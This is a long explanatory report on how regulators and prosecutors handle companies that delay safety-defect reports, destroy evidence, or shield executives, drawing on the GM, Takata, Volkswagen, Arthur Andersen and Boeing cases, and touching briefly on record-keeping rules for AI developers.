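In spring 2012 GM engineers visited a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault and noticed how easily the keys turned. They sent a colleague to a bait shop for fishing scales to measure the force. On May 22 they returned with better equipment and confirmed that, in most of the cars they tested from model years 2003 to 2007, the key turned with less force than GM specified.

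GM has admitted that some of its staff knew by about then that the switch was a safety defect. They already knew the cause, but instead of starting the formal recall process, they met outside it for more than a year while they looked for an affordable repair, worked out exactly which cars to recall, and prepared an explanation for NHTSA and the public.

GM employees told NHTSA in October 2012 that the company dealt with safety problems promptly and methodically. In April 2013 a lawyer suing GM over a woman's death in Georgia used X-ray photographs to show a GM engineer that the ignition switch had changed. He denied knowing of any change, then took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. GM still did not start the recall process. In June a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt's air bag failed to inflate.

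GM finally put the switch into its recall process in November 2013. Two days later, it told NHTSA that cases at this stage typically took about 13 days to reach a decision. This case took 87 days. A recall manager did not want to "rush a decision" that NHTSA would publish before GM could repair customers' cars. The committee approved the recall on January 31, 2014, and GM reported it to NHTSA on February 7.

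The recall began with about 700,000 cars and grew to 2.59 million, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2015). GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped frontal air bags from inflating. GM's compensation fund, which judged claims individually, linked the switch to 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). The fund could also count crashes in which the air bags were not the problem, such as those caused by a sudden loss of power steering.

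#### What GM was punished for

In May 2014 GM agreed to pay NHTSA a $35 million civil penalty, which was the most the agency could then seek for a related series of violations and equal to about two hours of GM's revenue.

The criminal case cost GM far more. In September 2015 the company forfeited $900 million under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and accepted an independent monitor. Congress has never made late reporting of a defect a crime in itself, so prosecutors had to bring other charges.

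Federal prosecutors charged GM under Section 1001 with concealing its ignition-switch defect from NHTSA. A concealment charge requires a legal duty to disclose, which came from the rule that automakers must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists.

The other charge was wire fraud against customers. GM's dealers had sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch under a program that certified the cars' ignition systems and keys. Prosecutors also cited the five-day rule as one reason GM had a duty to tell those buyers about the defect.

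### Takata's falsified tests

Takata supplied air-bag inflators to most of the world's large carmakers. Some inflators could burst when they fired, spraying metal fragments at the car's occupants.

Takata gave carmakers false test data on its inflators from 2000 to 2015. Executives withheld the truth from customers even after air bags had begun to rupture and injure people, according to JURIST's *Takata company pleads guilty to air bag fraud* (2017). By early 2018, the DOT Office of Inspector General had counted recalls covering an estimated 37 million vehicles, along with 15 deaths and more than 220 injuries in the United States, and the toll has since risen.

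The Takata case exposed a different gap in the five-day rule than the GM case did. Carmakers cannot determine that a part is defective if its supplier has falsified the evidence. The rule addresses this by requiring equipment makers to report defects too, so Takata itself had to report truthfully to NHTSA.

In November 2015 Takata accepted a civil penalty of $200 million for failing to report the defect on time and giving NHTSA incomplete or inaccurate information. The National (2024) reported that it was still the largest penalty in the agency's history, ahead of a later one against Ford. Takata had to pay $70 million in cash and would owe the rest only if it broke its commitments or NHTSA found further violations.

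In February 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud for defrauding carmakers, which had relied on false data when they bought its inflators. Of the $1 billion it agreed to pay, $850 million was for carmakers' recall costs and $125 million was for injured people, according to Constantine Cannon's *Takata Pleads Guilty to Airbag Scheme*. The remaining $25 million was a fine. Takata filed for bankruptcy four months after the plea.

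### Early-warning data

Congress had tried to reduce NHTSA's dependence on companies' judgment long before either scandal. In 2000, after Firestone tires on Ford Explorers failed and caused many deadly crashes, it passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. Manufacturers must now regularly send NHTSA information that might reveal a defect, such as warranty claims, customer complaints, and claims of deaths and injuries, whether or not they think anything is wrong. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) sets out the details.

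The Act also requires manufacturers to report recalls they carry out abroad, and it created the 15-year maximum sentence for misleading the government about deadly defects.

NHTSA had noticed an unusual number of air-bag complaints about GM cars by 2007, years before GM's engineers identified the cause. But complaints show only that air bags are failing, not why, and the agency did not find the cause on its own. An audit ordered after the GM recalls blamed weak data analysis, staffing and training in NHTSA's defects office, according to Work Truck's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015).

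### Bigger penalties

In December 2015 Congress tripled the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations, from $35 million to $105 million. The cap had been $800,000 before the TREAD Act. Inflation adjustments have since raised it to about $139.4 million, with a maximum of $27,874 for each violation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024). Those figures still apply in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price data needed for this year's increase, as White House budget director Russell Vought explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026).

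Under today's cap, GM could have faced a fine of about $54 per recalled car, compared with roughly $14 in 2014. Both amounts are well above the dollar a better key would have cost, so the size of the fine probably mattered less than whether anyone at GM expected to pay it.

The civil penalty for knowingly filing false or misleading reports is capped at about $1.4 million for a series of violations, much less than the cap for late reports. A false report can therefore cost a company less in civil penalties than a late one, though anyone who lies also risks criminal prosecution.

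NHTSA has used its larger powers mostly by negotiating consent orders, including those with Hyundai and Kia in 2020. In 2023 Volvo Group North America, a truck and bus maker separate from Volvo Cars, accepted a $130 million penalty for late recalls and for failing to report deaths and injuries (NHTSA, 2023). The agency had opened its inquiry more than four years earlier.

In November 2024 Ford accepted a $165 million penalty, the second-largest in NHTSA's history, over faulty rearview cameras. NHTSA raised owners' complaints with Ford in July 2020, Ford presented its own data on camera failures a month later, and Ford issued the recall in September, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls*. NHTSA concluded that Ford had acted too slowly and had given it inaccurate or incomplete information, which Ford disputed. The penalty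 was nearly five times GM's, although Ford's delay was far shorter.

Headline penalty figures overstate what companies pay the government. Ford paid $65 million of its $165 million penalty up front, according to Fortune (2024). It had to spend another $45 million on complying with the law, and NHTSA deferred the remaining $55 million.

NHTSA has also begun to rely on a stricter kind of deadline. Under the standing order that applied to Cruise, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems within one or five days of receiving notice of the crash, without waiting for a committee to decide anything. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports concerned crashes that had happened months earlier (Shepardson, 2025). NHTSA could see the problem from the dates alone, which it could not have done with GM's switch.

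For ordinary defects, the agency still depends heavily on complaints from owners. In November 2026 it began investigating more than 1 million Honda vehicles after hundreds of complaints about engines that failed to restart (Miller, *Over 1 million Honda, Acura vehicles face federal review*, 2026). In December it began investigating possible brake-assist failures in nearly 262,000 Jeeps (Miller, *Nearly 262,000 Jeep SUVs face federal review over potential brake assist failure*, 2026).

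### Reporting duties in other industries

Other regulators start the reporting period earlier. The table compares the carmakers' rule with the main federal duties for medical devices, consumer products, chemicals and nuclear plants. Like NHTSA, the nuclear regulator (NRC, 2026) has kept its penalties at the 2025 level.

| Industry | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who must report | Maximum civil penalty |
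|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (49 CFR 573) | Determining that a defect is safety-related | 5 working days | Vehicle and equipment makers | $27,874 per violation, $139.4 million per related series |
| Medical devices (21 CFR 803) | Learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if they must act to prevent substantial harm to the public | Manufacturers and importers, and hospitals under separate deadlines | $15,000 per violation, $1 million per proceeding, before inflation adjustments |
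| Consumer products (15 U.S.C. 2064) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, after an investigation of normally no more than 10 working days | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | $120,000 per violation, $17.15 million per related series |
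| Chemicals (15 U.S.C. 2607(e)) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment | "Immediately", which the EPA generally treats as 30 days | Manufacturers, importers, processors and distributors | $49,772 per violation per day |
| Nuclear plants (10 CFR 21) | Information reasonably indicating a defect or violation that could create a substantial safety hazard | 2 days after a responsible officer learns of it, with up to 60 days beforehand to evaluate the problem | Directors and responsible officers of plants and their suppliers | $372,240 per violation per day |

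The medical-device rule contrasts most clearly with GM's system. A manufacturer generally "becomes aware" of a reportable event when any of its employees does, so it cannot wait for a committee. It must also report when the device was only a possible cause. Under that standard, GM would have had to report individual air-bag deaths from 2004, though not to explain them.

The nuclear rule puts the duty on specific categories of people as well as the company. It also handles slow investigations better than the carmakers' rule. A plant or supplier that cannot finish evaluating a possible defect within 60 days must send the regulator an interim report describing the problem and giving an expected completion date. Under this rule, GM's staff would have had to send one by the summer of 2012.

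Failing to report can also be a crime in some of these industries. Prosecutors charged executives of Gree, whose dehumidifiers caught fire, under the consumer-product law. Aviation companies have had to disclose safety-critical design information since 2020. Several states now set deadlines for AI developers to report critical safety incidents.

### Do short deadlines do harm?

A regulator that demands reports early will receive many about problems that turn out to be minor, and may overlook the serious ones. The FDA receives more than two million medical-device reports a year, far more than its staff can investigate individually. NHTSA has struggled to keep up with far fewer. An inspector general's report described by Insurance Journal (2023) found that 26 of 27 sampled defect investigations from 2018 and 2019 missed the agency's own targets for timeliness.

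This is a good argument against collecting data that nobody has time to read, but it is weak against the five-day rule, because carmakers file only around 1,000 recalls a year and each report concerns a defect that somebody has already identified. GM's engineers could have told NHTSA in May 2012 which part was failing and roughly which cars had it. That report would have helped the agency more than hundreds of further complaints.

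Short deadlines may also discourage companies from investigating. If the deadline runs from the date a company reaches a conclusion, its staff have a reason to put off concluding anything, as GM's did. An earlier starting point leaves less room for delay, but a company might then avoid tests whose results it would have to report. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the tests companies avoided.

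Regulators can reduce the temptation to wait by attaching fewer consequences to a report. Under the consumer-product rules, a company can report a possible hazard while denying that its product is defective, and does not automatically have to recall it. A carmaker's defect report, by contrast, leads straight to a recall. GM's staff wanted parts, a repair and a full explanation ready before they told NHTSA anything, and that preparation took up much of the 20 months. A duty to send a preliminary warning, without committing to a recall, would have given them less reason to wait.

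Reporting deadlines can't make a company look for hazards, so some laws let regulators order tests as well as reports. For example, the EPA can require a manufacturer to test a chemical when the agency lacks the information to judge the risk.

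## What happens when a company destroys the evidence?

Destroying records to obstruct a federal agency is a felony with a maximum sentence of 20 years, four times the ordinary maximum for lying to the agency. Volkswagen employees deleted thousands of documents around the time the company confessed to its emissions fraud in 2015, which led to a separate conviction of the company for obstruction of justice.

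When a company destroys evidence, prosecutors rely mainly on two laws from 2002. Neither law does much about companies that put little in writing.

### The shredding at Arthur Andersen

Congress passed both laws after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had committed a huge accounting fraud. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron. On October 9, 2001, Nancy Temple, one of Andersen's in-house lawyers, noted that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was "highly probable". The next day a partner urged 89 employees to follow the firm's document retention policy. He told them that if they destroyed something under the policy and somebody sued the next day, "that's great".

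Temple and the head of the Enron audit team, David Duncan, repeated the reminder over the next two weeks, and staff destroyed large numbers of paper and electronic files. Duncan began to destroy a document marked "smoking gun" in front of one of the firm's own forensic investigators, saying "we don't need this". The shredding continued until November 9, the day after the SEC served a subpoena. The policy itself prohibited staff from destroying related information when someone had threatened litigation.

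At the time, it was a crime to corruptly persuade someone else to destroy documents, but not to destroy them oneself. So prosecutors charged Andersen with persuading its own employees to destroy documents, and a jury convicted the firm in 2002 after ten days of deliberation. The government never criminally charged the firm over its Enron audits.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Arthur Andersen's conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), but the firm had already collapsed. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if the firm "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". The Court held that only people conscious of wrongdoing can corruptly persuade others, and that they must have a particular official proceeding in mind.

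### The two laws from 2002

Congress had already closed the gap by the time of the reversal. Section 1512(c) of the criminal code makes it a crime to corruptly destroy, alter or conceal a record or other object to keep it out of an official proceeding, even if the person acts alone or the attempt fails.

An official proceeding can be before a court, a grand jury, Congress or a federal agency, and it need not have begun. Several courts have required something more formal than a "mere investigation", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024).

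Section 1519 has a wider reach. It covers anyone who knowingly destroys, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct the "investigation or proper administration of any matter" within a federal agency's jurisdiction (U.S. Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, 2011). It also applies to someone who acts in anticipation of such a matter. If an engineer at the brake company deletes the two failed tests because she expects the regulator to ask about them, she could be guilty even if the regulator doesn't know the brake exists.

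*Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit), requires that obstruction be a substantial purpose of the defendant, though not the only or main one. An employee's wish to free up disk space as well is therefore not a defense by itself. Prosecutors also don't have to show that the defendant knew the matter was a federal one.

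Section 1519 also bans false entries, so it can apply to a misleading report as well as a missing one. The robotaxi company Cruise accepted a charge of this kind over its crash report.

#### How the Supreme Court narrowed them

John Yates, a commercial fisherman, got rid of undersized red grouper to avoid a fine, and prosecutors charged him under Section 1519 with destroying a "tangible object". In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him 5–4. The lead opinion limited the phrase to objects used to record or preserve information. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that a fish is plainly a tangible object, and that someone who hides a murder victim's body is no less culpable than someone who burns the victim's diary.

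The *Yates* ruling matters to manufacturers because much of the evidence about a dangerous product is the product itself. A company that crushed its faulty ignition switches would probably not violate Section 1519, but it would if it deleted its measurements of them. Prosecutors could still use Section 1512(c), because both sides in *Yates* accepted that "other object" in that section covers any physical evidence. But they would have to prove that the company meant to keep the switches out of an official proceeding.

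*Fischer v. United States* (2024) concerned the part of Section 1512(c) that applies to anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. Prosecutors had used it against Joseph Fischer, who was accused of joining the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Six Supreme Court justices limited it to acts that impair evidence for use in the proceeding, or attempts to do so. The provision still covers creating false evidence, and the evidence can include witness testimony.

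This changes little for a company that shreds documents, which is the conduct Congress had in mind. But it helps a company that only stonewalls, because prosecutors can no longer treat delay or lobbying as obstruction under this law if nobody tampered with the evidence.

| Law | What it bans | What the evidence must relate to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1512(b)(2) | Corruptly persuading others to withhold or destroy evidence | An official proceeding | The persuader must be conscious of wrongdoing and foresee a proceeding (*Arthur Andersen*) |
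| 18 U.S.C. 1512(c)(1) | Corruptly destroying, altering or concealing any record or object, or trying to | An official proceeding | An ordinary investigation may not be formal enough |
| 18 U.S.C. 1512(c)(2) | Corruptly obstructing in other ways, or trying to | An official proceeding | The act must impair evidence (*Fischer*) |
| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Destroying, concealing or falsifying records | Any federal agency matter, including one the person only expects | Objects count only if people use them to store information (*Yates*) |

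### Volkswagen's deletions

Shortly before Volkswagen formally admitted its cheating on September 3, 2015, its U.S. lawyers prepared a litigation hold, an order to keep all relevant documents. On August 26 they sent the text to an in-house lawyer at headquarters in Wolfsburg, whom the statement of facts calls Attorney A.

The next day Attorney A met several engineers to discuss how the cheating software worked. He told them that a hold was imminent and that they should check their documents. Several took this to mean that they should delete documents before the hold began. He repeated the advice on August 31 at a meeting to prepare for the admission, and more employees, including supervisors, deleted files. The hold took effect in Wolfsburg on September 1.

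It did not stop the destruction. That day, employees realized that an engineering firm in Berlin, which had helped create the software and was half owned by Volkswagen, would have copies. At least two of them asked their contacts there to delete documents. On September 3, the day of the admission, the head of engine development obtained from a colleague's office a hard drive containing supervisors' emails, and he later asked his assistant to throw it away.

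Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that about 40 employees of the company and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents to protect Volkswagen and themselves. Volkswagen's investigators later recovered "large portions" of the material forensically, though the agreement doesn't give an exact share.

#### Why it was a separate crime

The conspiracy charge covered nearly ten years of deceiving regulators and customers. The deletions came as that deception was ending and were meant to keep investigators from learning who had taken part. They violated a different law, Section 1512(c).

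The obstruction count added at most $500,000 to Volkswagen's possible fine, because the rule that allows a fine of twice the gain or loss did not apply to it. But the obstruction also raised the company's culpability score under the federal sentencing guidelines by three points, from eight to 11. With a score of eight, the guidelines' minimum fine would have been about $13.7 billion instead of $17.1 billion, because the minimum multiplier for the $8.5 billion loss would have been 1.6 instead of two.

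Without the obstruction, the starting figure would have been lower, and the same cooperation discount and credit for earlier settlements would have reduced Volkswagen's fine to zero. Prosecutors would surely have adjusted the other terms rather than accept no fine, but by this calculation the obstruction accounts for the entire $2.8 billion.

The statement of facts also describes an earlier incident, in July 2012, when engineers used a document to explain the software to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy it. Nobody was investigating Volkswagen then, and the obstruction section of the statement covers only 2015. Section 1512(c) would have been a poor fit without a proceeding in view. Section 1519 might have applied, because the EPA had to certify the cars every year, which is arguably the "proper administration" of a matter within its jurisdiction. Prosecutors would still have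 had to prove that the supervisors were thinking of the EPA.

### Why destruction can be easier to prove

To prove criminal concealment, prosecutors may have to explain to a jury how an engine or a flight-control system works and then argue about what an engineer believed years earlier.

Deleting a file is a single act, often with a recorded date, and jurors can understand it without technical knowledge. Under Section 1519, prosecutors do not have to show that the file was important or that the company had done anything else wrong. Timing can be strong evidence of intent. An engineer who keeps a file for six years and deletes it the day after hearing of a litigation hold will struggle to explain the deletion innocently. Colleagues may testify, and copies often survive on backups or other people's computers.

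Prosecutors can lose even when they prove intent. In *United States v. Katakis* (2015), they proved that the defendant meant to delete emails, but not that he had succeeded. He had at most moved them to his "deleted items" folder. The appeals court held that this did not amount to concealment under Section 1519, which, unlike Section 1512(c), does not mention attempts.

Andersen's case also shows that a written document-retention policy can make intent harder to prove, since a manager can claim to have been enforcing the rules. Successful destruction also weakens the case for the underlying offense. If Volkswagen had recovered none of its deleted files, prosecutors might have had a stronger obstruction charge but weaker evidence of the fraud.

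### Quieter ways to leave no evidence

#### Disappearing messages

In *Arthur Andersen*, the Supreme Court observed that companies create retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that following a valid policy is ordinarily not wrongful. The same reasoning covers a chat system that deletes messages after a set time. A company that chose the setting years ago for every employee has probably not committed a crime, unless a specific rule required it to keep the messages.

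Destroying records carries more legal risk once a company expects an investigation. If managers move a discussion of a newly found hazard to an app that erases messages, so that the regulator will never see it, prosecutors can argue that they destroyed records in contemplation of a federal matter. Leaving automatic deletion running after a lawsuit begins can also hurt a company in court. During Epic Games' antitrust suit against Google, Google's staff chats kept disappearing after 24 hours unless employees chose to save them. The judge told jurors in 2023 that they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and Epic won. A safety agency reviewing a product has no jury that could be told to draw that inference, and it may not know that the messages existed.

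#### Sending safety discussions through lawyers

A company can lawfully withhold confidential communications with its lawyers that seek or give legal advice. In *Arthur Andersen*, the Supreme Court gave the example of the drug maker Upjohn, which had been entitled to keep such documents from the tax authorities.

Attorney-client privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the facts in them, as the Supreme Court held in Upjohn Co. v. United States in 1981. An engineer who copies a lawyer on a failed brake test does not make the result privileged. A regulator can still ask the engineer about the test, and any duty to report the defect still applies. The privilege also does not cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud.

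In practice, officials must know enough to ask. A company that labels its safety reviews as legal advice may be wrong about most of them, but the agency would have to challenge the label, perhaps in court, while the product stays on sale.

#### Not writing conclusions down

On September 15, 2015, Attorney A addressed 30 to 40 Volkswagen employees. When one asked what to do with new documents that might harm the company, he advised them to keep new data on USB drives and save only final versions on the company's system, and then only if "necessary". Prosecutors could call this concealment if the aim was to keep the drives from investigators, but they would have a much weaker case against an employee who never wrote down the harmful conclusion.

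Section 1519 applies to records, so it does not cover unrecorded thoughts or conversations. GM's staff did something close to leaving no record when they kept the ignition switch out of the formal recall process. Investigators can still question employees under oath, where lying is a crime. But employees forget, and they can honestly disagree about what a meeting concluded.

Regulators can do more by requiring companies to submit the document in advance, as the nuclear regulator does with its interim reports. Filing a false report is then a crime, and failing to file one is a violation that the agency can see.

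### What records must AI developers keep?

AI laws require relatively little record-keeping. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) lets developers redact parts of the safety documents they must publish, for instance to protect trade secrets, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be kept for 10 years after the system goes on the market. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a category that includes frontier models, also sets a 10-year period for model documentation.

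These periods are longer than most investigations, but they apply mainly to finished documents. California's rule requires a developer to keep the text it redacts, but does not clearly cover the raw output of a dangerous-capability test or a safety researcher's warning that was left out of published documents.

The obstruction laws fill only part of that gap. A test log is a record, and a stored copy of a model probably is too, because a computer file preserves information. A developer that deleted either to keep it from a federal agency could face a charge under Section 1519. If the purpose was only to mislead a state regulator, prosecutors would need a state law. A developer that routinely erased its test logs after 90 days would probably break no federal law, unless it expected a federal agency to ask for them.

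## Are executives personally liable?

An executive who lies to a regulator, joins a scheme to deceive one or orders staff to shred records commits a crime, just as any other employee would. Officers are criminally liable for crimes they commit, conspire to commit or help others commit, according to Doyle's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2013), an overview written for Congress. They are not normally liable just because they run a company that broke the law.

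The main exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which covers food, drugs and medical devices. It allows prosecutors to convict a manager who had the power to prevent a violation and did not, even if the manager knew nothing about it. Boeing, Volkswagen, General Motors and Takata made aircraft, cars and car parts, so the doctrine was of little use against their managers.

### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

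Joseph Dotterweich was president of Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabeled or adulterated. Prosecutors charged the company and Dotterweich with a misdemeanor under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, without proof that he knew of the shipments.

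The Supreme Court upheld Joseph Dotterweich's conviction 5–4 in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that consumers cannot check drugs for themselves. If prosecutors could punish only the company, a fine might become a "license fee" for illegal business. The crime therefore extended to everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment. Frankfurter refused to list the jobs that qualified and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries.

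Thirty years later the Court applied the rule to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse. The FDA wrote to Park again, and inspectors found rodents there again in March 1972. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

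In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the convictions 6–3 and explained that prosecutors must prove the defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the defendant failed to do so. A job title alone does not prove this. But officers must set up systems to prevent violations as well as fix the ones they hear about, so a president who delegates sanitation is still responsible for whether the delegation works. The Philadelphia letter was damaging evidence because it had warned Park that his system was failing.

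The law does not require what is "objectively impossible". Defendants can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation, and if they offer some evidence, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they had the power to prevent it. Running a large company is a weak defense. The Court noted that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 stores, it did not follow that Park could do nothing about basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

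The responsible corporate officer doctrine generally applies only to "public welfare" or "regulatory" laws that impose strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of a guilty mind, according to a legal treatise quoted by Schwee (2021). The Clean Air Act also lists "any responsible corporate officer" among the people prosecutors can charge. But the Act's ban on false filings requires knowledge, so that language would not have helped prosecutors convict a Volkswagen executive who was unaware of the cheating.

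### Is it fair to punish someone who did not know?

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, called it a fundamental principle that "guilt is personal". He thought Congress would have to state clearly that officers could be convicted of crimes they had neither taken part in nor known of.

The majority replied that somebody had to bear the risk, and that Congress had placed it on people who could at least find out about the danger rather than on a helpless public. In *Park* the Court added that executives choose their positions. In 1948 the Senate voted to soften the rule by requiring willfulness or gross negligence, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the change.

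These answers were easier to accept when the punishment was $50 than in the case of Jack DeCoster, who owned the Iowa egg producer Quality Egg, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer. Officials traced a 2010 salmonella outbreak to the company, and by one government estimate about 56,000 people fell ill. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. They said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated, and prosecutors did not prove otherwise. The judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison.

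An appeals court upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). It held that the law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' acts, and that three months was a "relatively small" penalty. Judge Raymond Gruender cast the deciding vote because the trial judge had found the men negligent. But he agreed in his concurrence with the dissenting judge that imprisoning people purely for their position would raise serious constitutional concerns, so two of the three judges doubted that a careful executive could constitutionally be imprisoned. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

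The "relatively small" argument is also weaker for some drug executives. In 2007, three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty "solely as responsible corporate officers" (quoted in Mondaq's *Responsible Corporate Officer*). They received no prison time, and the most serious consequence was their later exclusion from federal health programs. Such exclusions have lasted up to 12 years, which can end a career in the industry.

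### How often prosecutors use the doctrine

Prosecutors rarely use the responsible corporate officer doctrine against executives. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) identifies only 13 prosecutions of drug and device executives under the doctrine since 2000, involving six companies. All but three alleged personal involvement, which the doctrine does not require. Of the 16 largest drug-company settlements from 2000 to 2015, only Purdue's led to charges against executives under the doctrine.

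Most of the executives sentenced to prison were accused of knowing what was happening. Four executives of Synthes, a device maker that tested bone cement on patients without approval, received five to nine months. Shaun Thaxter, the former chief executive of the drug maker Indivior, received six months in 2020 over its marketing of an opioid-based addiction treatment, according to Ropes & Gray's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* (2020).

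Daval and colleagues want prosecutors to use the doctrine more, because charges that require intent miss executives who were merely negligent. They argue that the threat of prosecution alone doesn't keep companies honest, given how much misconduct has come to light. That is fair evidence that the threat is weak, though nobody can count the violations it prevented. Defense lawyers at the FDA Law Blog replied in *No Walk in the Park* that the study had confused several separate legal principles. They noted that the Act already holds anyone who personally breaks it strictly liable, officer or not.

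Federal policy has since moved away from such cases. In *Executive Order 14294* (2025), President Trump called strict-liability offenses "generally disfavored" and told agencies to consider civil penalties instead. The order covers offenses under federal regulations, but Dotterweich and Park broke a statute, so prosecutors could argue that it does not apply. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) predicted that the order could significantly reduce criminal cases under the food and drug law. The Justice Department has also dissolved the branch that supervised those cases. Cases against companies continue, and a court was due to sentence the cheese maker Abuelito's in October 2026 over a deadly listeria outbreak, according to Food Safety News' *The Justice Department Is Still Enforcing the FDCA* (2026).

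### What chief executives sign

After the Enron fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed on a US stock market to personally sign certifications with each annual and quarterly report.

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, including procedures that bring material information to their attention. Section 906 requires a second certification, that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs it knowing it is untrue faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the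 violation is willful.

Unlike the *Park* rule, the criminal provision requires proof of what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive prosecuted under the Act. He blamed subordinates for the company's accounting fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

The certifications protect investors, and a safety hazard matters to them only if it could affect the company's value. GM rejected a better ignition key that was too cheap to matter to its accounts, though drivers' lives depended on it. Even when investors care about a hazard, the signed report goes to the SEC, not to the agency that could order a recall. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both MAX crashes, paid $1 million in 2022 to settle SEC claims that he had misled investors. No authority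 penalized him for what Boeing had kept from the FAA.

### Who was actually charged

#### Boeing's chief technical pilot

Mark Forkner was the only Boeing employee charged with a crime over the 737 MAX. Prosecutors indicted him in October 2021 on six counts. The judge dismissed the two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and left four counts of wire fraud.

The central question at the trial in Fort Worth, Texas, was whether Forkner had learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at low speed. Prosecutors relied on the message about lying to regulators, which he had sent after a simulator session. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that he had confirmed the change when Forkner phoned him afterwards. Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, told jurors that Forkner had lied to her.

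Forkner's lawyers said he learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash. Their only witness, a Boeing test pilot, testified that Forkner had reported the incident as a simulator malfunction and that MCAS could not have activated in the simulated conditions. No email, text or memo recorded Loffing's call, and Boeing's engineers kept sending Forkner's group a document with the old description of MCAS. The defense called the case "a massive corporate failure", according to JD Supra's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal*. On March 23, 2022, the jury acquitted him in less than two hours, as AviationPros reported in *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*.

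Forkner's acquittal is hard to reconcile with Boeing's admission that he and a colleague had discovered the change in 2016 and hidden it. But the company had reasons to accept an account that blamed two employees and cleared its senior managers. The jury also needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so the acquittal does not show that the FAA had been told the truth.

#### Volkswagen's engineers and managers

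Volkswagen is the only one of the large transport cases in which courts sent managers to prison. The table lists the main sentences, with details of the 2025 verdicts from Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025), Daily Sabah and DW.

| Defendant | Role | Court | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer who helped develop the cheating software | US, 2017 | 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine |
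| Oliver Schmidt | Manager of Volkswagen's US environmental and engineering office | US, 2017 | 7 years in prison and a $400,000 fine |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Munich, 2023 | 21 months, suspended, and a €1.1 million payment |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development, 2007 to 2011 | Braunschweig, 2025 | 4½ years in prison |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | Braunschweig, 2025 | 2 years and 7 months in prison |
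| Department head | Diesel emissions control | Braunschweig, 2025 | 22 months, suspended |
| Head of development | Volkswagen brand | Braunschweig, 2025 | 15 months, suspended |

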